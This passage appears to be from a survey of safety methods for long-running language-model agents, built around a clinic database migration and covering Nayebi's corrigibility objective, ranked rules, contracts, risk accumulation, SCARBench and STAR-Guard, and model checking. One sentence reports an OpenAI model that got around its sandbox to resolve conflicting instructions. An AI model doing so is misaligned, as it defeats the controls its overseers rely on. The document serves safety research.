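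In one example, a car comes to an obstacle. It can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane line by a shorter or a longer route. The top rule is to avoid being blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The two middle rules, to stay in the lane and to keep a safe distance from obstacles, are not ranked against each other. Every way past the obstacle beats stopping, and the shorter route across the line beats the longer one. But squeezing past and crossing the line are incomparable, so the developers may choose either. If they later rank the two middle rules, they can settle that choice without reversing any earlier preference.

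Censi and colleagues prove that it is equally harmless to merge rules of equal rank, for instance into a weighted sum, or to add a new rule at the bottom. But a rule for a newly discovered danger seldom belongs at the bottom, and inserting it higher up can reverse earlier preferences. When every rule has its own rank, the method becomes a lexicographic order, with the same weakness that a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it.

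If the clinic hasn't ranked data against credentials, pausing and finishing are incomparable, and the agent may do either. This is fine for a car choosing between two harmless routes but not for an agent handling patient records. Before the run, the clinic could use the method to find pairs of outcomes that its rules don't rank, and ask the manager to rank them. These decisions are as much moral as technical. In another driving example, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. It hits the object if avoiding collisions that are its own fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause. Censi and colleagues think that, ideally, national regulations would set such priorities after public discussion.

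### Nayebi's ranked objective

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a ranking to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Its requirements come from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when asked, neither prevent nor seek its own shutdown, create only agents that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task.

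The setting is an off-switch game, in which the agent and a human each see only part of the situation. In each round the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. In the one-round version, acting at once also disables the off-switch. The agent has five separate scores, listed here from most to least important:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
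| U₂, switch access | Minus the change the agent causes in the chance that the off-switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus its average effect on a set of auxiliary scores, a form of attainable utility preservation |
| U₅, task | Its usefulness, between −B and B |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. This is a weighted sum, but Nayebi spaces the weights so that it works like a lexicographic order. Besides decreasing from α₁ to α₅, they must satisfy:

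- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c) · α₅

Here c is the smallest nonzero penalty U₄ can give. If B and c are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. If c is 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅.

The task can't outweigh the safety components because its score is capped. Tiny safety gains don't keep the agent from pursuing the task either, because it can get the best possible score on all four safety components in a single round by waiting and sending a true message with minimal impact. That leaves only the task to optimise. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-round game behaves this way. Part of the proof replaces each unapproved action with waiting, which raises the total score by at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is 1 with the weights above.

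The proof assumes that the human answers whenever the agent waits. The clinic's manager is away, so the game doesn't model the Friday problem. An agent that waited anyway would leave the credentials active all weekend, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is acceptable.

Deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In Nayebi's counterexample, a human approves every proposal, although each approved action is worth −2 and shutdown would be worth −1. To show that people benefit, he also assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the available information suggests that shutdown is better than the action, and that shutdown at the start is not harmful on average.

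### Several rounds and new agents

The multi-round version adds up the scores over T rounds, multiplying those in round t by γᵗ. It also lets the agent create other agents, which inherit its five components and weights exactly. These agents are therefore corrigible by design, as long as nobody alters them.

The ranking holds only if the safety gain in the present round outweighs anything the agent could earn in later rounds. Each safety margin, such as the gain of 1 above, must therefore exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score of one round. Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3 when c is 1, and suggests clipping the rewards if γ is higher. In fact, γ must be below 1/9, because the margin for low impact is less than α₄ and the largest possible score exceeds 4α₄. The score is that large because three other weights are larger than α₄. An agent with such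 a γ gives a result three rounds away less than 1/700 of the weight of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan a five-day migration.

Nayebi also limits the probability that an imperfect agent ever acts without approval, lies or has a harmful impact. The limit is

ε · C · (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾)

where ε combines the errors in the agent's learned scores and in its planning, and C is smaller when the margins are larger. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the sum in brackets is more than a billion, so the limit is useful only if the errors are minute. The true probability of failure may be much lower, but the theorem can't show that.

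The other two multi-round guarantees are weaker. The first concerns a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Even if the agent never fails in the ways just listed, the theorem shows only that the chance of the meter approaching 1 over 100 rounds is at most about 99.5%. The second guarantee, that people benefit overall, requires every safe round to be worth at least B on average. Since no round can be worth more than B, every safe round would have to be worth exactly B, and the formula then allows no error.

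Nayebi next considers an attacker who rewrites the agent. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions. To prove this, he constructs an agent that runs some other program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. A program that could always predict the misbehaviour could also predict whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular agent, or checking any agent for a limited number of steps.

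For the limited check, Nayebi has a verifier simulate the agent many times. He defines an agent as safe if it has no chance of misbehaving within the chosen number of steps. But the verifier in his proof outputs "safe" whenever its estimate of that chance is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass.

In the first version of his paper, from July 2025, he claimed the first implementable framework for corrigibility with guarantees over several steps. But Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already described a safety layer that adds corrigibility to advanced agents, proved that it works in a large class of non-hostile environments, and tested it in simulations. In the version published in February 2026, he claims only the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, and adds that the results are not "a turn-key solution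 for current LLMs". The work does establish that a ranking can be exact when the safety goals are few, when each has a best score the agent can reach immediately, and when the task reward has a ceiling. The goal "lose no records over five days" doesn't meet the second condition, because the agent can't reach its best score immediately.

### When every option breaks a rule

Suppose the clinic sets two hard conditions: no credential may stay active overnight, and no action may carry more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a record. On Friday evening, neither pausing nor finishing satisfies both. A constrained decision process then has no solution, and the agent needs another way to choose.

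*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives three reasons why a self-driving car might face this problem: other road users break the rules, the specification is too strict, or an assumption is wrong. The clinic, for example, had wrongly assumed that the agent could always revoke its credentials. When the car faces this problem, its planner uses minimum-violation planning, which means it breaks the rules as little as possible, taking their priorities into account.

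Ranking rules works only if each rule measures how badly an outcome breaks it. Censi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit with a fixed penalty for any violation. Once the car is over the limit, slowing down doesn't reduce the penalty, so they suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead. For a collision with a person, they would measure the energy transferred to the body. The clinic should likewise count the hours that a credential stays live.

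Rules about order need a different measure of violation. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) bases its measure on which steps would have to be removed from a run for the rest to comply, and on the rule's priority. By this measure, making one deletion before approval is a smaller violation than making 900.

The clinic can also combine ranks and weights, as in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), which arranges rules in ranked levels and gives each rule a weight. The clinic could put lost records at the top, measured by CVaR with a small slack and a fixed limit. Live credentials and other privacy risks could share the next level, weighted against each other, and finishing on time could come last. This arrangement favours pausing on Friday evening, which is sensible because the clinic can still revoke a live credential on Monday but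 may never recover a lost record.

The agent shouldn't decide for itself that a violation is unavoidable. If it may break a rule whenever it finds no alternative, it has less reason to look for one. OpenAI's model had conflicting instructions about where to post its results, and it resolved the conflict on its own by getting around the sandbox. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve deliberate violations. At the clinic, a program outside the agent could check that every permitted action breaks a hard condition, apply the clinic's ranking, and alert someone on call.

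If nobody answers, the agent needs a default action that requires no approval. The default should depend on the stage. Pausing is reasonable during the deletion, but pausing halfway through the switch-over might leave doctors unable to open any records, so the default there might be to return to the old database. All other rules should remain in force. For example, an agent allowed to leave a credential live over the weekend would still need separate permission to use it.

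The clinic could also lessen the conflict beforehand. If the access system automatically ended every temporary credential at midnight, pausing at 8 p.m. on Friday would leave the two credentials live for a total of 8 hours instead of 120.

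## Passing conditions and risk from one stage to the next

The clinic could test every stage of the migration separately and still not know whether the whole run is safe. One stage may leave the system in a state that the next can't handle, and a tiny risk at each step can add up to a large one over a thousand steps.

### When safe stages make a safe run

Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gives a rule for joining the parts of a program. Hoare writes P {Q} R for the claim that if condition P is true before program Q starts, condition R will be true when Q finishes. His rule of composition is:

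If P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R

Here Q₁; Q₂ means running Q₁ and then Q₂. The condition R₁ is both the result of Q₁ and the starting condition of Q₂. The two conditions can differ, as long as the result of one stage implies the starting condition of the next, because Hoare's other rules let people replace a result with anything it implies.

For example, suppose the copying stage guarantees that every old record has an identical copy in the new database, and the next stage assumes only that the new database has at least as many records as the old one. The guarantee implies the assumption, so the stages are compatible. They wouldn't be if the two conditions were swapped, even though people might describe both as "the copy is complete".

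Hoare has a similar rule for repetition. If one pass through a loop preserves a condition, any number of passes will. Suppose the agent copies records in batches and marks each record it copies. The clinic then only has to show that copying a batch preserves the condition "every marked record has an identical copy in the new database". Once every record is marked, the copy is complete.

These rules guarantee a result only if the program finishes. A copying stage that runs forever satisfies P {Q} R whatever R is, so the clinic also needs deadlines. Hoare also assumed that evaluating a condition changes nothing, but an agent's checks can have side effects. For example, an agent might test a backup by restoring it to the wrong machine and overwrite the data there.

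*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) extends this way of reasoning to systems with many interacting parts, such as cars. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's environment and G is what the component must guarantee when A holds. A contract is consistent if some component could fulfil it, and compatible if some environment could satisfy its assumption. If a migration stage assumes nobody will use either database for five days, its contract is consistent because the stage is easy to build, but no working clinic could satisfy the assumption.

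The main advantage of contracts is that people can develop the parts separately. In an example from *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), a company builds one component and orders another from a supplier. If each component fulfils its contract, and the two contracts together imply the product's specification, the product will meet that specification. The clinic could likewise replace its copying model with a newer one that fulfils the same contract, without re-examining the deletion stage. Xiao and colleagues use contracts to supervise an agent's tool calls while it runs.

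### A handover that fails

Suppose the clinic writes these contracts for the last three stages, with the old database locked throughout:

| Stage | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | The agent has copied every record. | Every old record has an identical copy in the new database. |
| Switch over | Every old record has an identical copy in the new database, and the manager has approved. | The clinic's software uses the new database, which has a copy of every old record. |
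| Delete | The clinic's software uses the new database, which has a copy of every old record. | The old database is empty, and the new one has every record. |

Each stage's guarantee appears to cover what the next stage needs. The switch-over finishes at seven in the evening, and the agent starts deleting at eight the next morning. Overnight, the company that supplies the new database runs its routine job for removing duplicates, which merges any records that share a surname, date of birth and address. The clinic has three pairs of twins as patients, and each pair now has a single record. In the morning, the agent deletes the originals. The backup still contains them, but somebody has to notice the problem before the clinic discards the backup.

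The agent did what each stage required of it. The switch-over's guarantee was true at seven, but what the deletion stage assumed was false when it ran at eight. Hoare's rule assumes that each program starts at the moment the previous one ends, and he lists parallel execution among the subjects his rules don't cover.

Benveniste and colleagues describe adding rely conditions to contracts for programs that share data. A rely condition states what the environment may do to the shared data while an operation runs, and a matching guarantee states what the operation itself may do to it. They say that missing information about interference through shared resources is a recurring cause of failures between manufacturers and suppliers.

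Doctors are using the new database, so the clinic can't rely on nobody changing it. Once a doctor adds a prescription, that record is no longer an identical copy. The clinic needs a condition that stays true after every permitted change, such as "every patient number in the old database has its own record in the new one". New registrations and prescriptions leave this true, but merging two patients makes it false. The rely condition should therefore allow other people and programs to add and edit records but not to merge or remove them, and it should also apply between stages.

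Comparing patient numbers again at eight would have caught the error this time. But if the supplier's job had run a night later, the check would have passed and the originals would have been gone before the error appeared. The condition has to hold after the deletion too. When the clinic refined its goal, it made the database administrator responsible for keeping the new records, but the administrator doesn't control the supplier's job. The clinic needs either the supplier to turn off the job or a setting that stops it from merging patients.

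### How small risks accumulate

Hoare's rule requires that each stage always deliver its result. A language-model agent will sometimes fail, so the clinic must also know how failures add up across the stages.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give a lower limit. Suppose that at every safety-critical step the agent has at least probability ε of a violation, given that it has committed none so far. It then has at most a 1 − ε chance of getting through one step safely, and at most (1 − ε)² of getting through two. For n steps:

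P(at least one violation) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With a risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of a violation over 1,000 steps is at least 63%. If the clinic wants that chance to be at most 0.1%, the risk per step has to be about one in a million.

The steps don't have to be independent, but the risk at each step must be the risk given that the agent has committed no violation so far. Suppose that in one run out of a thousand the agent misreads the deletion rule at the start and breaks it at every deletion, while in all other runs it never breaks it. Each deletion then has a 0.1% risk on its own, and so does the whole run, because an agent that gets the first deletion right will get the others right too. The 63% applies to mistakes that can newly arise at any step. And n counts only the steps at which a violation is possible, so a long conversation doesn't by itself increase the risk.

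If the risk never falls below some fixed ε, an agent that keeps working will eventually commit a violation with probability 1. Shen and colleagues prove that this also holds for shrinking risks if their lower bounds ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … have an infinite sum. For example, if the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of getting through n steps safely is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero. In Shen and colleagues' counterexample, the risks are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to only 1, and the agent has about a 29% chance of never committing a violation. So a risk of failure at every step makes eventual failure certain only if those risks have an infinite sum.

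An agent may also reach a state where no violation is possible, for instance after it revokes its last credential. The clinic's run ends after five days, so the theorem about endless runs matters more to a company that runs an agent for years.

### Dividing a limit among the stages

To keep the risk of the whole run below a limit Δ, the clinic can give each stage i a share δᵢ of the risk, so that the shares add up to no more than Δ. This works whether or not the stages are independent, because the probability that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of the stages' failure probabilities.

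The simplest way to divide the permitted risk is into equal shares. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008) proposes a better method for controlling machines under random disturbances. An upper stage searches for the best division, while a lower stage computes the best plan for each division. In their example, a race car can turn a corner faster by following a more difficult path, so it makes sense to take more of the permitted risk where it saves the most time. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) uses a separate share for each constraint at each time step, so three constraints over 1,000 steps need 3,000 shares.

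For a small version at the clinic, suppose the chance of losing any record must be at most 1 in 10,000, which is 10 in 100,000. Each stage becomes safer with more hours of checking, and halving its risk takes twice as many hours. The table gives risks per 100,000 runs:

| Stage | Hours to reach a risk of 1 | Equal share | Hours | Best share | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 3.33 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
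| Switch-over | 4 | 3.33 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Deletion | 25 | 3.33 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 4.0 |
| Whole run | | 10 | 9.0 | 10 | 6.4 |

The best division allows the most risk in deletion, the most dangerous stage, because reducing risk there takes the most hours. The limit for the whole run stays the same, and the clinic saves 2.6 hours, which it could use to lower that limit.

A stage uses up its share of the allowed risk even if nothing goes wrong. If the agent copies the records safely and the clinic then allows the full 10 in 100,000 for the remaining two stages, the risk measured from the start of the run can be more than 11 in 100,000. If the clinic allows the full 10 again before the deletion, that risk can be nearly 14 in 100,000.

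Finding each stage's risk is the harder problem. Ono and Williams assumed disturbances that follow a bell curve, so a program can calculate how much a larger safety margin reduces the risk. Nobody has a comparable formula for the risk that a language model overlooks a rule. The clinic would have to estimate that risk for each stage from tests, and confirming a risk of a few in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of runs.

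### Rules left behind in the history

An agent can also fail at a later stage by overlooking a safety rule from earlier in its own history. Suppose the manager tells the agent on the first day to make a backup before deleting anything, and on the fourth day asks it to carry on with the deletion. The rule still applies and is still in the text the model can read, but nobody has repeated it. Shen and colleagues call this kind of failure GHOST, for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns".

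The SCARBench benchmark has 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. In each, a user gives an agent a task with a safety rule and later asks it to resume the task. Nobody attacks the agent or tries to mislead it. Every rule requires one action before another on the same object, such as backing up a file before deleting it. Each scenario has four versions, which vary whether the user repeats the rule when asking the agent to resume and whether the history in between is short or long. The long histories contain about 6,000 tokens (pieces of words) of harmless conversation, such as questions about authors from Kyoto.

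A program checks whether the agent completed the task, whether it followed the required order, and whether the final state is safe. It therefore catches an agent that deletes a file and repairs the damage afterwards. A strict failure is a matched pair of runs with the same long history in which the agent completed the task safely when the user repeated the rule, and unsafely when the user didn't. Shen and colleagues ran each version five times, which gives 515 pairs for each model:

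| Model | Unsafe completions, rule repeated | Unsafe completions, rule only in the history | Strict failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

In all seven models, not repeating the rule reduced safe completions more after a long history than after a short one. The extra loss ranged from 5.0 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 36.7 for Qwen3.5-4B, and was 13.4 for GPT-5.5. With short histories, GPT-5.5 completed only 1.0% of tasks unsafely whether or not the user repeated the rule, which is evidence that it did not take the user's silence to mean the rule had lapsed. It did badly only when the history was long and the rule appeared nowhere else.

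Some strict failures are probably due to chance, since a model can behave differently in two identical runs. But GPT-5.5's unsafe completions rose from 1.0% to 12.4%, an increase almost as large as its strict failure rate, so chance can't explain much of that rate. The strict failure rate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4% to 17.1%.

The experiment doesn't show why the models overlook the rule. Shen and colleagues suggest that a longer text may draw the model's attention away from it, but they didn't test this. The experiment also doesn't give a value for the ε in their theorem, which has to hold at every step. The 12.4% is an average over scenarios, and an agent may fail often in some and never in others.

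SCARBench also gives the agent at most five model turns to finish the resumed task, so it measures the effect of a long conversation, not of days of work. A history of 6,000 tokens is short for an agent that has been moving a database for days. The failure rate might be higher in such a task, or lower if the agent had applied the rule many times along the way.

### STAR-Guard and its limits

Shen and colleagues' remedy, STAR-Guard, has two layers. In the restoration layer, a language model reads each user message as it arrives. If the message contains a lasting safety rule, the model records what the rule applies to, which action triggers it, and what it requires. When the user later starts or resumes a task, a model looks for matching stored rules and adds them to the request.

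In the audit layer, an ordinary program checks each tool call before the call runs. It blocks any action that a rule forbids outright. If a required action is missing, the program performs that action on the same object, confirms that it worked, and checks the original call again. If deleting a file requires a backup, for example, the backup must be of that file.

With both layers, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 also had no unsafe completions, while the other four models had between 0.2% and 7.2%. Shen and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen3.5-4B, using long histories and unrepeated rules:

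| Defence | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder to follow earlier rules | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Summary in place of the history | 56.9% | 35.3% |
| Restoration only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Audit only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Restoration and audit | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The summary didn't make the agent safer, which is a bad sign for agents that compress their history. If the summary omits a rule, no later step can recover it. Either layer of STAR-Guard removes most unsafe completions, and adding restoration to the audit mainly helps the agent finish its task.

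STAR-Guard's guarantee holds only if its language models detect the rule, record it correctly and recognise later that it applies, and if its program links the rule to the right object and intercepts every call. The language models can fail in the same way as the agent. The guarantee also covers only one action at a time, and Dantas and colleagues consider enforcing safety over whole plans one of the most important open problems.

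STAR-Guard suits SCARBench well because it stores two kinds of rule, "do this first" and "never do this", and all the benchmark's rules are of the first kind. But a "do this first" rule enforces precedence without freshness, so the audit would accept a stale backup. If the manager's approval were missing, STAR-Guard could only block the deletion, since no program can supply that approval.

Finally, there may still be some risk even after 515 runs without a failure. Even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%. An agent with that risk each time it resumed a task would have a 45% chance of at least one violation in 100 resumptions.

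### Comparing the stages with the whole run

An agent may do worse on long tasks only because they have more steps. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test this. Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. If the results are independent, it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the number of repairs alone doesn't explain the result.

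To make the comparison, testers first divide the task into stages that a program can check. They start the same agent, with the same tools and instructions, from a saved checkpoint before each stage, with all earlier stages already complete. If qᵢ is the agent's success rate at stage i, then:

- Expected success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ
- Horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success on the whole run)

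In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero means the stage results correctly predict the result of the whole run. A negative value means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it notices and corrects its mistakes. The multiplication assumes a fixed path with no retries. If the agent can branch off or recover from a failure, the testers need a simulation of how one stage leads to another.

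Evaluators can also split the residual by stage by comparing each stage's success rate from its checkpoint with its success rate in whole runs that reached it. This shows where the agent starts to do worse than expected, but the cause may lie in an earlier stage. For example, a faulty edit in the first repair might do no harm until the third.

Peng and colleagues measured no residuals and found no earlier study that followed their whole procedure, but they cite results that make a gap plausible. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software problems arranged in 100 chains, agents solved 58.9% of problems when each started from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on problems that the same systems could solve from correct code. This is good evidence that an agent's earlier changes make its later work harder.

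In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs in which the agent compressed its history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have become long enough to need it. To find out which, the testers would have to repeat the same task with and without compression, keeping everything else the same.

The residual depends on the choice of stages and checkpoints, and two reasonable choices could give opposite signs. Peng and colleagues would then report the whole range and draw no conclusion about the sign. Small samples also add uncertainty. With 100 tests of each repair and 100 whole runs, their uncertainty formula puts the shortfall in the example between about twofold and nearly eightfold.

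The clinic could apply the method to safety by counting a stage as passed only if the agent completed it without a violation. However, the residual is not very informative about rare failures. If the stage results predict that 99.9% of runs will be safe, but 99% of rehearsals of the whole migration are safe, the residual is only 0.009, even though unsafe runs are ten times as common as predicted. The clinic should therefore compare the predicted and observed rates of unsafe runs directly.

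The clinic should also examine what each checkpoint contains. A tester who writes a new instruction for every stage will probably include the safety rule, like the users in SCARBench who repeated it, but in the real run the rule may be three days back in the history. The clinic can test each stage twice, once with the rule repeated and once with the history the agent would actually have.

The saved state can mislead in the same way. Suppose the clinic tests the deletion only from a checkpoint where the new database uses the old patient numbers. In the real run, the agent might copy every record correctly but assign new numbers, and a deletion stage that matches records by number could then fail. The contract has to hold for every state that satisfies the stage's assumption, and the checkpoint is only one of those states, so the clinic should test the deletion from several different results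 of the copying stage.

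## Checking a plan before it runs

Testing the deletion from several starting points covers only the situations that somebody sets up. Model checking searches every run allowed by a model, which here means a simplified description of the plan and its surroundings, not a language model. If it finds a run that breaks a rule, it returns that run as evidence.

### Searching a small plan

A shortened version of the clinic's plan leaves out the switch-over and the credentials. The agent copies the records, verifies a backup and asks the manager for approval. While the agent waits, the laboratory machine may send new results to the old database. If new results arrive, the agent copies them before it deletes the old records. Otherwise, it deletes the old records as soon as the manager approves.

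The clinic first writes this down as states and transitions:

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Start | *write* leads to Copied |
| Copied | *verify* leads to Backed up |
| Backed up | *approve* leads to Approved |
| Approved | *delete* leads to Finished, or *write* leads to Updated |
| Updated | *delete* leads to Finished |
| Finished | nothing |

What follows Approved depends on the laboratory machine. The clinic can't predict that, so its model includes both possibilities.

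Next, the clinic needs an automaton that recognises violations. A model checker usually builds one by negating the specification and converting the result into an automaton. Here the clinic can use the three-state automaton for the precedence and freshness rules, because it enters its Broken state exactly when the agent deletes without having verified a backup since its last write.

The checker then follows the plan and the automaton together. It starts from the pair (Start, Unverified) and lists every new pair it can reach after one action, then after two, and so on:

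| Actions so far | New pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | (Start, Unverified) |
| 1 | (Copied, Unverified) |
| 2 | (Backed up, Verified) |
| 3 | (Approved, Verified) |
| 4 | (Finished, Verified) and (Updated, Unverified) |
| 5 | (Finished, Broken) |

The last pair contains Broken, so the plan can violate the rules. The checker records how it reached each pair, so it can return the whole run as a counterexample: *write, verify, approve, write, delete*. The agent copied the late results after verifying the backup, so the backup lacks them. A rehearsal would have revealed the problem only if results had happened to arrive during it.

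The obvious repair is to verify again after Updated, which leads to a new state, Rechecked. The checker then finds no path to Broken. But more results could arrive during the second verification, and the model has no transition for that. If the clinic adds one that has the agent copy the new results and verify again as often as necessary, the plan has infinitely many possible runs. The checker still has only seven pairs to visit, because each repeat of the loop returns to pairs it has already visited.

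If results keep arriving, the agent stays in the loop, copying and verifying forever without deleting anything. That run breaks no prohibition, but it violates the liveness property "the agent eventually deletes the old records". Dantas and colleagues explain that a model checker finds such violations by searching for a cycle that a run can repeat forever without meeting the requirement. Locking the old database would remove the cycle.

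### Workflows that a program can read

Some agents already follow a plan in a form that can be checked. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let developers lay out an agent's work as a graph, whose nodes are steps such as a tool call, a call to a language model or a person's approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from four frameworks and combines it with an automaton for each rule. The program also looks for simpler faults, such as steps that lead nowhere and loops with no exit. To check whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without a person's review, it removes every review step from the graph and tests whether the tool is still reachable.

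Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had a structural fault, and ten had no step for human review. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical faults, so these counts don't measure how common such faults are. More informatively, the search found a path on which an email draft missed its review, although ten random runs of the same workflow had not taken that path. The structural checks were also fast, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

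The tool treats every branch in the graph as possible, so it may warn of runs that can't happen. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often it gives these false warnings. In LangGraph, the tool identifies review steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called "manager approval".

The rules need as much scrutiny as the graph. One of the sample rules, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after a deployment, so an agent that deploys first and asks afterwards would satisfy it. The clinic's freshness rule doesn't fit any of the seven forms in the tool's rule language.

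A graph also shows only the order of the steps, not whether each one works. *Lean4Agent* (2026) goes further by checking that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps have established, much as in Hoare's rule of composition. It explicitly assumes that a language model can deliver a step's result whenever the step's preconditions hold. The workflow would therefore pass the check even if the clinic's agent later overlooked 300 missing records when comparing the databases.

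AgentVerify, a system from 2026, avoids relying on the language model in this way. According to Dantas and colleagues, it treats the language model as an unpredictable part of a finite-state machine and checks rules about memory, tool calls and human approval. They rate the study at high risk of bias, but the idea is useful. If the clinic's agent may take any action at any time, the checker finds a violation at once, because the agent could begin by deleting. If software blocks every *delete* unless the automaton is in its Verified state, no sequence of actions can reach Broken, however long the run. This proves that the software enforces the rule whatever the agent does, but not that the agent will ever finish the migration.

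### Plans written in English

A plan that exists only as text must be translated before a model checker can read it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 for this. The system extracts rules from a user's request, turns them into temporal logic, and then translates both the rules and the plan into the language of PRISM, a model checker. It also translates the rules back into English and asks the user to confirm them. If the plan breaks a rule, the language model receives a list of the broken rules and tries again, for up to three attempts.

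Confirming the English doesn't guarantee that the formula is right. One of VeriPlan's template examples is the cooking rule that nobody browns the meatballs before mixing the ingredients, which it writes as

G (¬*brown* U *mix*)

The G makes the condition apply at every step, so when the cook browns the meatballs, the condition fails unless the cook is also mixing. The formula therefore forbids browning the meatballs as a separate step, even after the mixing is done. Without the G, the formula would match the English version. A user who sees only the English version could easily approve the formula.

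VeriPlan also lets users choose how strictly to enforce each rule, from 0 to 100%. The checker may skip any rule set below 100%, and a plan that breaks such a rule is still valid. This suits a preference for morning meetings better than a safety rule. In a scenario about moving hospital patients, one participant chose a strictness of 70% for the rule that nobody may travel without an escort.

Twelve people who tried the system rated its plans as better than those of a language model alone, and found the system more useful and satisfying. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often the plans obeyed the rules, so the study is evidence that people like such a check but does not show whether it makes plans safer.

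Translating the plan carries the same risk as translating the rules. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which GPT-5 classified whether plans met their specifications and achieved an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. But nobody checked that the formal models GPT-5 built described the plans correctly.

### Meaning, plan and trace

An agent must understand the rules to make a safe plan, but a safe plan does not guarantee a safe run. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests rule understanding, planning and execution separately with simulated household robots.

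At the meaning level, a language model translates safety rules into temporal logic. A program then converts each translated formula and the correct one to automata and tests whether the two accept exactly the same sequences. At the plan level, a program checks five plans for each of 91 long tasks. At the trace level, the agent carries out 211 short and long tasks, five times each. The program merges the runs of each task into a tree that branches where they diverge, and requires each rule to hold on every branch.

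These are the results for the four text-only models that took part at all three levels:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe and successful plans | Safe and successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 67.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

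The models that translated more rules correctly also made safer plans. This pattern didn't hold in the runs, where GPT-5 went from last place to first. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop between plans and runs to details such as the coordinates a model sends to the robot's controllers, which have no safety checks of their own. That is plausible, but the runs also used a wider set of tasks and more detailed simulated physics and rules, so the gap doesn't measure how much safety is lost when an agent carries out a given plan. GPT-5 did better when given images of the room, with 42.8% of runs safe and successful.

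Some rules can't be checked from the plan alone because it lacks the necessary information. If a plan contains the step "turn on the oven" followed later by "turn off the oven", a program can confirm that the oven doesn't stay on, but it can't confirm that paper towels are kept away from the oven while it's on, because the plan doesn't give the positions of objects. Similarly, the clinic can check that a copy comes before a deletion, but not that the copying command will move every record.

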